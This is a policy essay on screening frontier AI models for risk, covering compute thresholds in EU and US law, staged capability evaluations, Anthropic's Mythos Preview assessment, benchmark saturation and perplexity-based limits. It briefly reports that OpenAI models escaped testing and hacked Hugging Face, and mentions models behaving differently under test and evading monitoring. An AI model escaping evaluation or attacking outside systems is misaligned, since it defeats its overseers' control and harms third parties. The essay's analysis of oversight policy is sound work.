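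Heim and Koessler argue for this filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, the calculation costs almost nothing, and compute has tended to rise with capability. They would use it only as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and would base safeguards on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

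The EU's AI Act follows this design fairly closely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after an alert from its scientific panel, so the EU can correct misses as well as false alarms.

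California set its threshold ten times higher. Its law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

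A developer in California or New York can dispute the operation count, but has no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless. Such a procedure is less necessary there, because the company runs the second stage itself instead of sending the model to a government reviewer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check their claims.

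### What the compute count misses

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities come from larger training runs. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that developers were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A count of training operations leaves out the computation a model does in use.

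Better algorithms cause a second problem because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some took far fewer operations. The count includes reinforcement learning, so California's counting method would not put these models over its threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes a commenter who points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold, but it fails to flag most of the models the company released that year.

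The $10^{26}$ threshold has already failed in an important case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). McCandlish says reliance on the threshold left the incident outside the law. California's legislators had expected some misses, acknowledging in the findings of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

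Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a draft federal bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including small startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

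Both of them are probably right, because a fixed compute threshold makes more errors of both kinds as time passes. If the operations needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ today would take about $10^{25}$ in two years, and the California law would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more companies cross $10^{25}$ with ordinary products. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A revenue limit like California's would spare the startups Sacks worries about, but it would also excuse a small company with a dangerous model from the heaviest duties. The better remedy is to keep the threshold low and make the next step quick, so that an ordinary product above the threshold needs a few days of automated tests instead of a 5,000-hour study.

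### Automated tests and expert studies

Large developers already pair cheap tests with expensive ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated test can put thousands of questions about laboratory work to a model overnight, but a good score doesn't show that a novice with the model's help could do the work. To find out, a developer can run what the forum calls a threat simulation. Novices attempt the core steps of a harmless substitute task, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates.

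The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named the two stages "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Each automated evaluation had an indicator threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model might have a dangerous capability. A model that reached it could go to a deep dive, which might include laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group could also skip the deep dive and treat the capability as present.

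The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set an "alert threshold" for its early warning evaluations, with enough margin that a model would trigger the alert before it could reach the dangerous level between rounds of tests. The alert is a forecast about the model's successors, so a model that triggers it without having the dangerous capability is not a false positive in the usual sense.

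Anthropic's October 2024 policy selected models for a comprehensive assessment without first testing them for dangerous capabilities. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated since the last assessment. If the assessment could not rule out a dangerous capability, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards. It did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. Treating "don't know" on an intake form as a reason for referral follows the same rule, but the rule makes more sense here because a miss does much more harm.

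These margins are reliable only if developers forecast progress accurately, and progress can be abrupt. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, so a reassuring result at either stage is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The capability jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to resolve an unclear first-stage result when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Among other things, it was looking for a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research. As a quick first check, it plotted its models on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score and looked for a departure from the trend.

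Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. If a developer had tested every six months and allowed a margin of 6.8 points for half a year of normal progress, a model that far above the trend would have gained 12.6 points and exceeded the margin.

The index can show a jump but not its cause, so Anthropic interviewed the staff who had made the advances. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The AI models available during the work were from an earlier, less capable generation. Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public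 because the research details were sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information.

The interviews were a sensible second stage in one respect, because their evidence was independent of the benchmark scores. But the interviewees worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they may have misjudged how much their AI tools helped. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic had also scaled up its training compute, which would explain part of the jump without any help from AI. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend. This is mildly reassuring, since a large speed-up in research should have lifted later models too. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score does not show whether the frontier was still accelerating.

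Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If those evaluators can read the logs of who or what did each piece of work, they would have better evidence about the next unexplained jump than employees' memories.

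### When every new model trips the test

A first-stage test stops being useful once it flags every model. Its sensitivity is then 100% and its specificity zero, so a flag doesn't change the odds that a model is high-risk. An organisation may keep running such a test for years because it never misses a high-risk model.

Scores on general benchmarks can rise past a fixed alert threshold within a few years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when researchers published it in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. An alert set at 80% on a test like this would have cleared GPT-3 and flagged every frontier model from GPT-4 onwards.

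Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, explains the pattern. A simple version predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With $\alpha = 1$, a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%, and one two points stronger scores 88%. If the first model is already three points above the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 95%, and the same two-point gain adds only four percentage points.

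The capability index that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview relies on this method. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so not every model has to take every test, and a developer can replace easy benchmarks with harder ones without losing the trend (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). The index is therefore slow to saturate. However, it measures general capability, so a model could gain a specific dangerous skill while its overall score barely changed.

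When a test saturates, a developer should write a harder one, preferably closer to the full task that the experts will examine, rather than raise the alert score on the old one. If the old test saturated because models acquired the knowledge it measures, a higher cut-off mostly separates models by how they handle the faulty questions. While writing the new test, the developer can treat all new models as having the capability and ask the experts to test the safeguards. Pauker and Kassirer's upper threshold supports this choice once nearly every model that reaches full study turns out to be high-risk.

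If the first stage rules out too few models, the second stage has to do all the screening. A regulator with 40 reviewers and 20 flagged models could give each study 3,000 hours instead of 5,000, but the reviewers might not notice what the shorter studies miss. The regulator would do better to vary the depth of its studies. A model weaker than one the experts have already studied could get a short review of what has changed, such as its tools and safeguards, and the hours saved could go to the model that advances the frontier.

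### Perplexity as a trigger for safeguards

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different cheap measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model assigns probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next in a text of $N$ tokens, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

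$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. Lower is better. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose from 37% to about 45%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible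 milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea a week later. They proposed that developers show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. So far the proposal describes what to measure but sets no cut-off. Wilson and Jungner's screening criteria also call for a treatment, and the treatment here, a successor to today's monitors, doesn't exist yet.

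There may be little time to fill in those details. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer pace, loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months, compared with four and a half years at the older pace. The newer trend covers less than a year. The test text also came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the faster fall may reflect better training on code more than a general gain.

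Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains in training efficiency. A more efficient training run reaches a lower perplexity with the same number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

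In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the capability scores he used. Lorica (2026) repeats two of them in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

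| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set just below o3's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. With a score above 140 as the target condition, the screen would have missed both models that met it and flagged one that didn't. Kaplan picked these examples to make his point, so they don't provide an error rate, but they show that the misses can be large.

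His second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by adjusting how it trains. The developer therefore has control over the perplexity reading, much as a patient has control over answers to a questionnaire but not over a haemoglobin reading. His third is that a limit that applied only to pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

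Loss per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, a gap about as large as OpenAI's entire improvement since GPT-3.5. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided all developers used the same test text and none trained on it.

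Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit but much weaker against using it as one of several triggers. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He would track it alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to avoid monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If any one of these were enough to send a model to expert study, a developer would gain little by disguising its loss, and a model like o3 would be sent to the experts because of its capability score. The extra false alarms would be manageable with only 20 candidates a year. A developer that measured loss on the day pretraining ended could also book the virologists before reinforcement learning began.
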